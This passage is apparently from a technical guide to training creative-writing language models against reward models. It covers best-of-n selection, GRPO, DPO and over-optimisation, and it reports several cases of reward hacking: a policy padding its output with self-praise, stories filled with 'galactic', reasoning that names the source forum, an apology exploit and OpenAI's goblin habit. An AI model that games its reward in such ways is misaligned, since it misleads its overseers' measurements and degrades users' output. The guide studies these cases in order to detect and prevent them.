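An accuracy of 78% corresponds to a ρ of 0.77, and 60% to a ρ of 0.31. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the quality of the chosen draft is on average ρ times as many standard deviations above its own mean. Best-of-16 therefore raises quality by an average of 1.36 standard deviations at 78% accuracy and 0.55 at 60%. A typical selected draft would be better than 91% of the policy's drafts at 78% accuracy and 71% at 60%.

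| Drafts | KL divergence | Gain at 60% accuracy | Gain at 78% | Gain at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.55 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 0.72 | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.24 |

Choosing the best of four drafts with a judge that is 78% accurate improves quality more than choosing the best of 64 with a judge that is 60% accurate. Once a builder is generating about a dozen drafts, better comparisons will probably help more than more drafts.

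Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the true order. It is usually higher than the measured agreement with readers, because individual readers also depart from the average. If a single reader's choice matches the true order 65% of the time, and the reader's errors are unrelated to the reward model's, a reward model that agrees with 60% of readers' choices would match the true order about 74% of the time.

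When paid readers compared the LitBench reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring stories out of 64, those with a preference chose the higher-scoring one only 58% of the time. The two scores should lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so by the same reasoning, a correlation of about 0.06 between the score and a reader's own preference would be enough to produce that majority. With that correlation, the reward model would agree with a reader on two randomly picked drafts only about 52% of the time.

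All these figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable for the highest scores. With enough drafts, some will score well because of the reward model's mistakes, and gains in quality can eventually turn into losses.

### Selection tested by human readers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested whether professional writers prefer the text a reward model selects. They trained the reward model on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and the versions edited by trained writers, assuming that each edit improved the original. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 then wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and fine-tuned copies of the same models produced 20 edited versions of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text: the first draft, a random edit and the edit the reward model scored highest.

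The first drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the top-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and selection improved it by another 0.51. The experiment slightly understates the benefit of selection, because the team had already discarded any edit that scored below the first draft.

An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A builder could therefore leave close decisions to an editor and accept the reward model's choice when the scores are far apart.

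On whole stories, however, the same team's reward model did no better than guessing. It picked the preferred story 24% of the time on the four-story test by Xia and colleagues. It was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so this result is another reason to collect comparisons on the kind of text the policy will write.

Xia and colleagues also tested selection on stories. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The team then compared the stories picked by its own reward model, StoryReward, with those picked by other reward models. StoryReward's pick ranked lower in fewer than 30% of these comparisons. This shows that StoryReward was the better selector, but the team did not compare its picks with random drafts, so the test does not show how much readers gained from selection.

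### What training tries to maximise

Training builds the improvement into the policy, so the builder no longer pays for 16 drafts every time. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the reward is the reward model's score and β is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution. For each text,

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

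where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a poem has only three possible final stanzas, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each result by their total, about 2.15, gives the new probabilities, and stanza C rises from 10% to 34%.

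| Stanza | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at β = 1, with a KL divergence of 0.30 nats. At β = 0.5 it reaches 1.59, with a divergence of 1.06 nats. A policy that always wrote stanza C would get the full 2 points, but its divergence would be 2.3 nats. At β = 1 the penalty would reduce its score to −0.3, below the unchanged policy's 0.5.

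Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so how strongly a given β constrains the policy depends on the scale of the rewards. Disagreement among readers shrinks the gaps between scores, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A builder who switches to a new reward model should choose β again, preferably by watching the KL divergence. A very low β reduces variety by concentrating the policy on a few high-scoring kinds of text.

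The solution only changes the probabilities of texts that the reference model can already write, so a stanza with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. This fits Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated November 2026), which describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability.

### How training approaches the solution

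Nobody can calculate the new probabilities directly for real poems, because Z is a sum over every text the policy could write. Policy-gradient training approaches the solution through repeated small steps:

1. The policy writes a group of drafts for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each draft.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the draft's advantage.
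4. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make drafts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.
5. It limits the size of the change and applies the KL penalty, and the updated policy writes new drafts.

If four poems score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version of this method, also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the expected score. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average instead.

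Every token in a draft receives the same advantage. If a sonnet scores well because of its superb last line, training also makes its thirteen ordinary lines more probable. The superb line stands out only over many drafts, because it appears in high-scoring sonnets more often than the ordinary lines do.

The policy can also learn only from drafts it writes. If one draft in a billion has an original structure that readers would love, a training run with a few million drafts almost certainly won't produce it, so the reward model can't reward it. The builder could first add examples of such writing to the imitation training.

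How well a reward model trains a language model depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on how accurate they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model with 2.8 billion parameters learned from several reward models. A perfectly accurate one whose scores varied little produced worse results than less accurate ones whose scores varied more. If the rewards in the stanza example were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the order would still be right, but at β = 1 the differences would be too small to have much effect, and stanza C would stay at about 10%. Best-of-n would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the scale, but it also magnifies random differences between nearly equal drafts.

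### Training directly on the comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z.

Z is the same for every text for a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the stanza example at β = 1, C's probability rises from 10% to 34.3%, and the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 1.23. A's probability falls from 60% to 27.9%, which gives a logarithm of −0.77. The two logarithms differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two rewards. The trained policy therefore implies a score for every text it can write.

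Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(β log wᵣ − β log lᵣ),

where wᵣ is the winner's new probability divided by its reference probability, and lᵣ is the same ratio for the loser. At the start both ratios are 1, so the policy gives the reader's choice a 50% chance. Training then makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The push is strongest for pairs that the implied scores put in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

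A small β allows very large changes in probability. At β = 0.1, the winner's ratio has to be about 22,000 times the loser's for the predicted preference to reach 73%.

DPO needs no new drafts during training, so it is much simpler to run and takes less computation. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of a text better than PPO, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. None of these tasks involved writing fiction, and the models are small by current standards.

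The disadvantage of DPO is that the policy learns only from the stored comparisons. If its style changes during training, neither a reader nor a reward model evaluates the new kind of text. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing drafts written by the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, as Reddit stories do, the researchers first train the reference model to imitate the winning texts. DPO is a sensible first attempt for a builder with a few thousand comparisons of the policy's own drafts. A separate reward model makes more sense for someone who also wants to rank drafts or score new ones during training.

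### Three systems for creative writing

Three projects each trained a policy on creative writing, using a separate generative reward model as the judge. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly Chinese writing tasks. *Rewarding Creativity* (January 2026) covers story continuations, and *UniCreative* (April 2026) covers long texts and short greetings.

| System | Judge's accuracy | Test of the judge | Who judged the final writing |
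|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | 57.5% | 1,036 pairs of creative and workplace writing | Models, though people judged a related policy |
| Rewarding Creativity | 68.3% | 500 story pairs labelled by screenwriters | People |
| UniCreative | 80.7% | LitBench | Models |

The accuracies are not comparable with one another, because each judge faced a different test.

GRPO requires a numerical reward for each draft, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two drafts. Jia and colleagues therefore chose one draft at random from each group and had the judge compare every other draft with it. A draft gets a reward of +1 if it wins and −1 if it does not. A group of 16 takes 15 comparisons this way, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

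A draft that would beat 12 of the 15 other drafts in its group has an 80% chance of earning +1 and a 20% chance of earning −1, so its expected reward is 0.6. The expected reward therefore depends on the draft's win rate within the group and not on how decisively it wins. If the opponent is unusually good or bad, nearly all the drafts receive the same reward and the policy learns little. The team discarded a prompt when at least 13 of the 16 rewards were the same.

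Rewarding Creativity uses the same conversion. UniCreative changes the rewards to +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, then subtracts up to 5 points for an unsuitable length. It also subtracts 5 points if a long text lacks an outline or a short text has one. These penalties can outweigh the result of the comparison. For example, a greeting that wins but begins with an outline gets −3, while one that loses without an outline gets −2.

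UniCreative set β at 0.001. GRPO averages the KL penalty over the tokens in a text, so this value isn't comparable with β in the stanza example. The KL divergence of the larger policies levelled off at about 0.013 nats. If that figure is also a per-token average, the total is about 24 nats for a typical response of 1,850 tokens, far more than Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

### Why scalar judges won one comparison and lost another

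Jia and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, which was more accurate than their generative one (64.7% against 57.5%). They attribute the difference to the amount of training data. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 comparisons, including 30,000 of writing, while the generative model learned from about 10,000 writing pairs that the scalar model had helped to select. The team also had to stop training the generative model early because the training used only pairs that the model judged correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and by the end more than 95% of the pairs no longer produced such mixed results.

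Rewarding Creativity found the reverse. Its generative judge, with 32 billion parameters, reached 68.3% accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model of the same size reached 54.1%. With 500 pairs the margin of error is about 4 points, so luck can't explain the gap. Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs for training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair in both orders, and the team kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which its verdict was the same both times and matched the screenwriters'. The team first trained the judge to imitate these analyses, which brought it to 63.1%. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed.

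This filtering avoids a weakness in the experiment by Fein and colleagues, whose reasoning judges may have copied GPT-4.1's mistakes. It may also explain why the finished judge outperformed its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.0%.

The amount of data could explain both results. A language model can already generate text about plot and character before training on any comparisons, so a few thousand may be enough to adapt it. A scalar model has to learn to produce meaningful scores, and is more likely to do so with tens of thousands of comparisons. This is only a guess, because neither project trained both types on varying amounts of the same data. Rewarding Creativity also describes its data inconsistently. The main text emphasises the screenwriters' labels, but an appendix attributes the training preferences of both judges to language models. The Bradley-Terry model's labels may not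 have been as good as the other judge's.

UniCreative's judge is harder to assess. A separate model lists criteria for each request, such as emotional resonance and brevity for a wedding greeting, and the judge uses them to choose a winner. The paper describes the 80.7% as agreement with commercial language models. But the scores it gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 match those that Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with Reddit votes, so the 80.7% probably measures agreement with the votes too. If so, the judge did slightly better than the best scalar model in LitBench, which scored 78%. The experiment doesn't show how much the criteria contributed, because the paper compares the trained judge only with an untrained version.

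### What readers thought of the results

The best evidence comes from Rewarding Creativity, because people compared the finished stories on 300 new prompts. Before reinforcement learning, its 72-billion-parameter model was trained on a large collection of stories and then on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Evaluators preferred the stories it wrote after reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons and those it wrote before in 17.5%. When the later stories were compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, evaluators preferred them in 59.1% of cases and Gemini's in 25.4%.

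To isolate the effect of the judge, the team repeated the training with the Bradley-Terry model in place of the generative judge and changed nothing else. Evaluators preferred the stories from the policy trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time, so a more accurate judge led to writing that people liked better. The stories were short continuations written from a detailed outline and character profiles, so the result is weak evidence about whether the policy could invent a good story by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

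Jia and colleagues ran a smaller human test on Writing-R1, a policy they trained by the same method from a model that could already follow instructions. On 166 prompts, evaluators preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the starting model 13 times, and saw no difference 106 times, so even this modest test detected an improvement. Against a policy trained with the scalar model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time, so the test does not establish whether the pairwise method was better.

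People did not judge Writing-Zero itself, which started from a model without instruction training. A reward model the team trained on human preferences for its 211 test prompts scored Writing-Zero at 3.84, the starting model at 1.23, and a policy trained with the scalar judge at 2.83. The scalar judge was more accurate than Writing-Zero's judge on held-out pairs, yet the policy trained against it eventually wrote gibberish. Training also led that policy to add praise of its own work. Explanations of how well the response met the request made up 22% of its average output, compared with 4% of Writing-Zero's. Held-out accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation during training, though the two runs also turned verdicts into rewards differently.

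That failed policy scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public test that a language model marks, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero. UniCreative's main result is on the same test, where the score of its largest policy rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. In literature and art, one of the test's six subject areas, the score rose from 73.7 to 80.8. On short greetings, automatic judges rated 93.6% of the policy's texts as excellent, up from 68.0%.

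No human readers compared UniCreative's final texts. Its results show that the policy learned to score well with automatic judges and to use outlines where its builders wanted them. The failed policy's 8.87 would be 88.7 on the scale UniCreative uses, higher than every model's overall average in its WritingBench results, where OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 85.3. The two teams may have used different versions of the marking model, but a test that gives such a high score to unreadable text can't show that people would enjoy the writing.

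## How far to optimise, and the signs of having gone too far

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its writing at first. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising but the writing gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers call the score the proxy reward because it stands in for what readers prefer, the gold reward. Developers can see the proxy reward at every step of training but can learn the gold reward only by asking readers, so they can easily miss the point where the writing starts to get worse.

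### Random error and systematic error

Suppose that a draft's score is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with the text. A high-scoring draft is then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the share of a draft's lead in score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The share of a draft's above-average score that reflects better quality is the square of ρ, the correlation between score and quality. A reward model with 78% accuracy has a ρ of 0.77, so a draft that scores 10 points above average is about 6 points better. At 60% accuracy, it is only about 1 point better. Because the share is the same at every score, selecting more strictly always brings better drafts, though random error of this kind makes the gain smaller.

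A policy can exploit systematic errors in its reward model. Suppose that in a set of comparisons no story is over 1,500 words, and the longer ones tend to win. The reward model learns to add a point for every extra 500 words. That works up to 1,500 words, but the policy can keep raising its score by writing stories of 3,000 or 5,000 words, long after readers have lost patience. A chance error raises the score of a single draft, but an error tied to a feature of the text raises the score of every draft with that feature, so training makes the feature more common. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained an apology, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

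Even random error can do serious damage if it has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while its texts are no better than before training. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the reference model writes a certain piece of nonsense once in a million drafts, and the reward model gives it 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty keeps raising quality, as long as there are better texts to find.

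In tests of two open reward models, the scores mostly looked like a bell curve, so heavy tails may be uncommon in practice. A builder can check by plotting the scores of a few thousand drafts and reading the drafts with the most extreme scores. Rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which Jia and colleagues used, remove the danger of heavy tails because no single text can earn a huge score.

### Measuring the rise and fall

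Tracing the gold reward through training requires accurate measurements of quality at many points, which would be very expensive to get from human readers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead defined the gold reward as the score given by the InstructGPT project's six-billion-parameter reward model. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general requests, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each smaller model and recorded both that model's score and the gold reward.

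The gold reward rose and then fell, and simple formulas described the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy is

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b how fast the harm builds up. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. For best-of-n the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). The figures below use a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen only for illustration.

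| Drafts | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 nat | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

Halving b would double the peak gain and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

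Results on a single prompt depend a good deal on luck, which can't be seen in the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 drafts. The top draft among 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward and a far lower gold reward. The top draft among 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward was slightly higher than that of "A sponge". A builder who checks only a few prompts could conclude that optimisation was still helping, or that it had never helped.

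Larger reward models gave higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not work as well as having 8,000. These labels contained no disagreement, so a builder who relies on human readers may need more comparisons. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

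Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. With the penalty, the policy settled at some divergence, where its gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised policy passing through the same point. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at that divergence, but without any measurable gain in gold reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. A builder should still expect to choose a stopping point by testing, whatever the value of β.

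KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A limit of 6 nats may therefore allow plenty of optimisation with best-of-n but little with reinforcement learning.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should postpone the peak. If a builder divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the predicted gain is 1.2 for a single run to 16 nats and 4.0 for the same distance in four stages. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it, and it must fail when the number of stages is very large.

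The experiment's main weakness is that it used a large reward model in place of human readers. It measured how far the small reward models drifted from the large one, so it could not detect any fault that the large one shared with them. But Stiennon and colleagues had already found a similar rise and fall with human labellers, in policies trained as far as 250 nats from the reference model.

### Over-optimisation in fiction

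Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues observed the same pattern with the LitBench reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model released in 2026, to write stories for LitBench's prompts. Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 stories per step. At intervals, they had Qwen write 96 stories for a separate test, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model scores each story on 22 criteria.

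| Training | Reward model's score, late in training | Best test result | Test result at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the score kept rising while the test result fell. By the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy also writes out its reasoning before each story, and the reward model never scored this reasoning. The share of it that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

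In the second run, another language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent stories every five steps and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to be rewarding. A smaller model then checked every new story for these faults, and each one lowered the story's score by half a point. GLM 5.2 reported garbled fragments of text at step 15, excessive length at step 25, stakes inflated to a cosmic scale at step 40 and sentimental epilogues at step 50. Several later faults were in the plot, such as villains who change their minds after one short speech (step 95) and a final twist in which a harmful act is found to have saved lives (step 135).

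No human readers judged these stories. GLM 5.2 also graded the test, so the second run may have done well partly because it avoided what GLM 5.2 scores poorly. That objection doesn't apply to the first run's decline, since that run used no penalties. The size of the decline is uncertain, but a policy that writes about the galaxy for every prompt has clearly gone wrong.

A natural remedy is to train the reward model to recognise the faults. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues trained a new reward model after adding about 15,000 pairs in which the losing reply had at least one of the known faults. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different faults. This did not show up in accuracy on held-out comparisons, which was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one. However, the new pairs came from automatic rules, and fresh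 human judgements might have corrected more.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but is still prone to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human ones. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove the decline. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the models' implied reward scores was a useful guide to which models wrote good summaries.

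### What more comparisons can buy

More comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, so they should let a builder optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out a limit on how much further. If a builder has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality over the reference model is at most

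σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible texts, not the logistic function. The quantity p is the share of all possible texts that would suit a given prompt, and it represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If every text suits every prompt, p is 1. If prompts fall into a thousand kinds with no texts in common, p is 0.001, and only about one comparison in a thousand helps with a particular prompt.

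The proof deals with the two limits separately. It assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the reference model chooses texts without knowing their quality. For the divergence limit, a standard inequality from information theory says that, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to the reference model can't produce rare, excellent texts often enough to exceed this bound.

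The data limit comes from the number of texts compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The comparisons contain no information about any other text, so its expected quality is only average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared texts suit the prompt. Even a policy that always produced the best of these could do no better than the best of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula allows for using an average text when none of the compared ones is good.

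Aouad and colleagues also proved that a builder can achieve at least about 70% of the bound when M and K are large. The builder takes about √(2M) texts and has judges compare every pair, which nearly reveals the full ranking even if the judges are noisy. The builder then chooses the best suitable text.

| Comparisons | Bound with p = 1 | Bound with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 2.47σ |
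| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 3.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 3.90σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1 million, at $1.50 each, would raise the cost from $15,000 to $1.5 million. The bound would rise by only 21% if p = 1, but by 58% if p = 0.001. Extra data is therefore worth more when the prompts have little in common, though nobody has measured p for fiction.

The formula also shows how far to optimise. Once the divergence K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise the bound and makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors. With M = 10,000 comparisons, this threshold is 9.9 nats if p is 1 and 3.0 nats if p is 0.001. Best-of-16 uses 1.8 nats, which caps the gain at 1.92σ in either case.

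A reward model can fall short of the bound. One with 60% accuracy gains only 0.55σ from 16 drafts, and more data could help it considerably. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of their comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, added about 1.1 points of accuracy. Each doubling requires twice as many new comparisons as the one before.

The experiments support the general shape. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each small model to select from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 57.1% for a formula with gains proportional to M. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger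 evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact curve. The two larger models favoured √(log M) more clearly.

These tests differ from human comparisons of fiction. A model judged the responses, and the prompts mixed code, mathematics and everyday requests, with only 8 of the 128 test prompts involving creative writing. The team plotted scores for one creative prompt, and their distribution departed from a bell curve, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which would make outstanding texts rarer than the theory assumes. The team did not train any policy, and left human preferences and comparisons collected during training to future work. For a builder who already has tens of thousands of comparisons, the results favour keeping part of the budget for comparisons of the policy's newer texts.

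### The goblins in ChatGPT

A fault in a reward can also spread through a widely used product without any obvious drop in quality. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains how several of its models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The company first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, because one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and may even be charming.

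The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and a second investigation found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language that undercuts pretension. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

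To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The company thinks that the style spread from responses written with the instructions to those written without them, and that a feedback loop then strengthened it. In that loop, rewarded responses contained goblins, some of the model's responses became examples for later imitation training, and the next model learned to write about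 goblins from the start. The imitation data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

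This is the company's own account, and it doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons. The company also reports no experiment in which it repeated the training without that reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial. The account doesn't show that readers liked the responses less, which over-optimisation in the strict sense would require. The case does show how a small preference for one kind of phrase can grow over several generations of models while the usual evaluations stay normal; people discovered this habit by noticing a word and counting it.

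### Checks during training

A builder can have the reference model write several hundred texts for a fixed set of prompts and save them. Each checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, then writes for the same prompts, and a program compares its texts with the reference model's. The comparison has to cover whole collections because a policy that has collapsed onto a few kinds of output can still score well on every output judged separately, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out.

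Length is the easiest sign to check. The policy that Jia and colleagues trained against a scalar reward model wrote texts about 50% longer than those of a model trained only by imitation. Word use is nearly as easy to check. A program can count how many texts contain each word and list the words whose share of texts has grown most. If "lantern" appears in 2 of 300 stories by the reference model and 20 of 300 by the new checkpoint, chance would produce a jump this large less than once in 10,000 times. The same method works for opening phrases and closing sentences. To find habits of plot, a person or a language model has to read high-scoring drafts for several prompts and list what they share.

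The next step is to find out whether the reward model is responsible. The builder can compare the scores of drafts for the same prompt with and without the feature, as OpenAI did. Drafts with lanterns may differ in other ways, so the builder can also edit the lantern out of some and score them again. A similar test can expose a bias before training begins. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When such an edit also shortened the summary, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6%.

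These checks show that the writing has changed, but only fresh human comparisons can show whether readers mind. The readers should resemble the intended audience and should not have supplied the training comparisons. The prompts should be new, and nobody should know which policy wrote which text. In the invented example below, readers compare each checkpoint with the reference model on 400 prompts. The third column is the win rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the average rise in score.

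| Training step | Average rise in score | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 86% | 63% |
| 150 | 2.3 | 91% | 61% |
| 200 | 2.6 | 93% | 52% |

The builder should keep the checkpoint from step 100. Each actual win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the checkpoint from step 150 may be just as good, but it has moved further from the reference model with no sign of a benefit. By step 200 the decline is too large to be chance. The gap between the last two columns widens from the start, which is an early warning that readers notice little of each rise in score. At $1.50 per comparison, the whole test costs $2,400.

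Simpler stopping rules work badly. *EvalStop* (2026), a study of how to schedule many training jobs on shared computers, compared several. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward. A rule based on an outside evaluation of quality was right in 98.3% of the cases where it stopped a run, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. The study did not involve creative writing, and how well its rule works depends on how well the evaluation measures quality.

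Human comparisons also miss repetition across stories. A reader who sees only one pair can't know that the charming goblin in the first story appears in a hundred others. The builder should therefore ask some readers to read five or six texts by each policy in a row before choosing between them, and should keep counting words even while the win rate rises.

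## What happens when many readers are reduced to one score

A reward model that has learned readers' choices perfectly can still steer a policy towards writing they enjoy less. Builders usually pool the choices of many readers and fit one score to each text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to readers with different tastes ranks texts by win rate, the share of comparisons each text wins, and not by how much readers enjoy them on average. In voting theory, this rule is called the Borda count. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that builders adopt it through their training objective even when they mean to stay neutral between readers.

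### A divisive poem and a safe one

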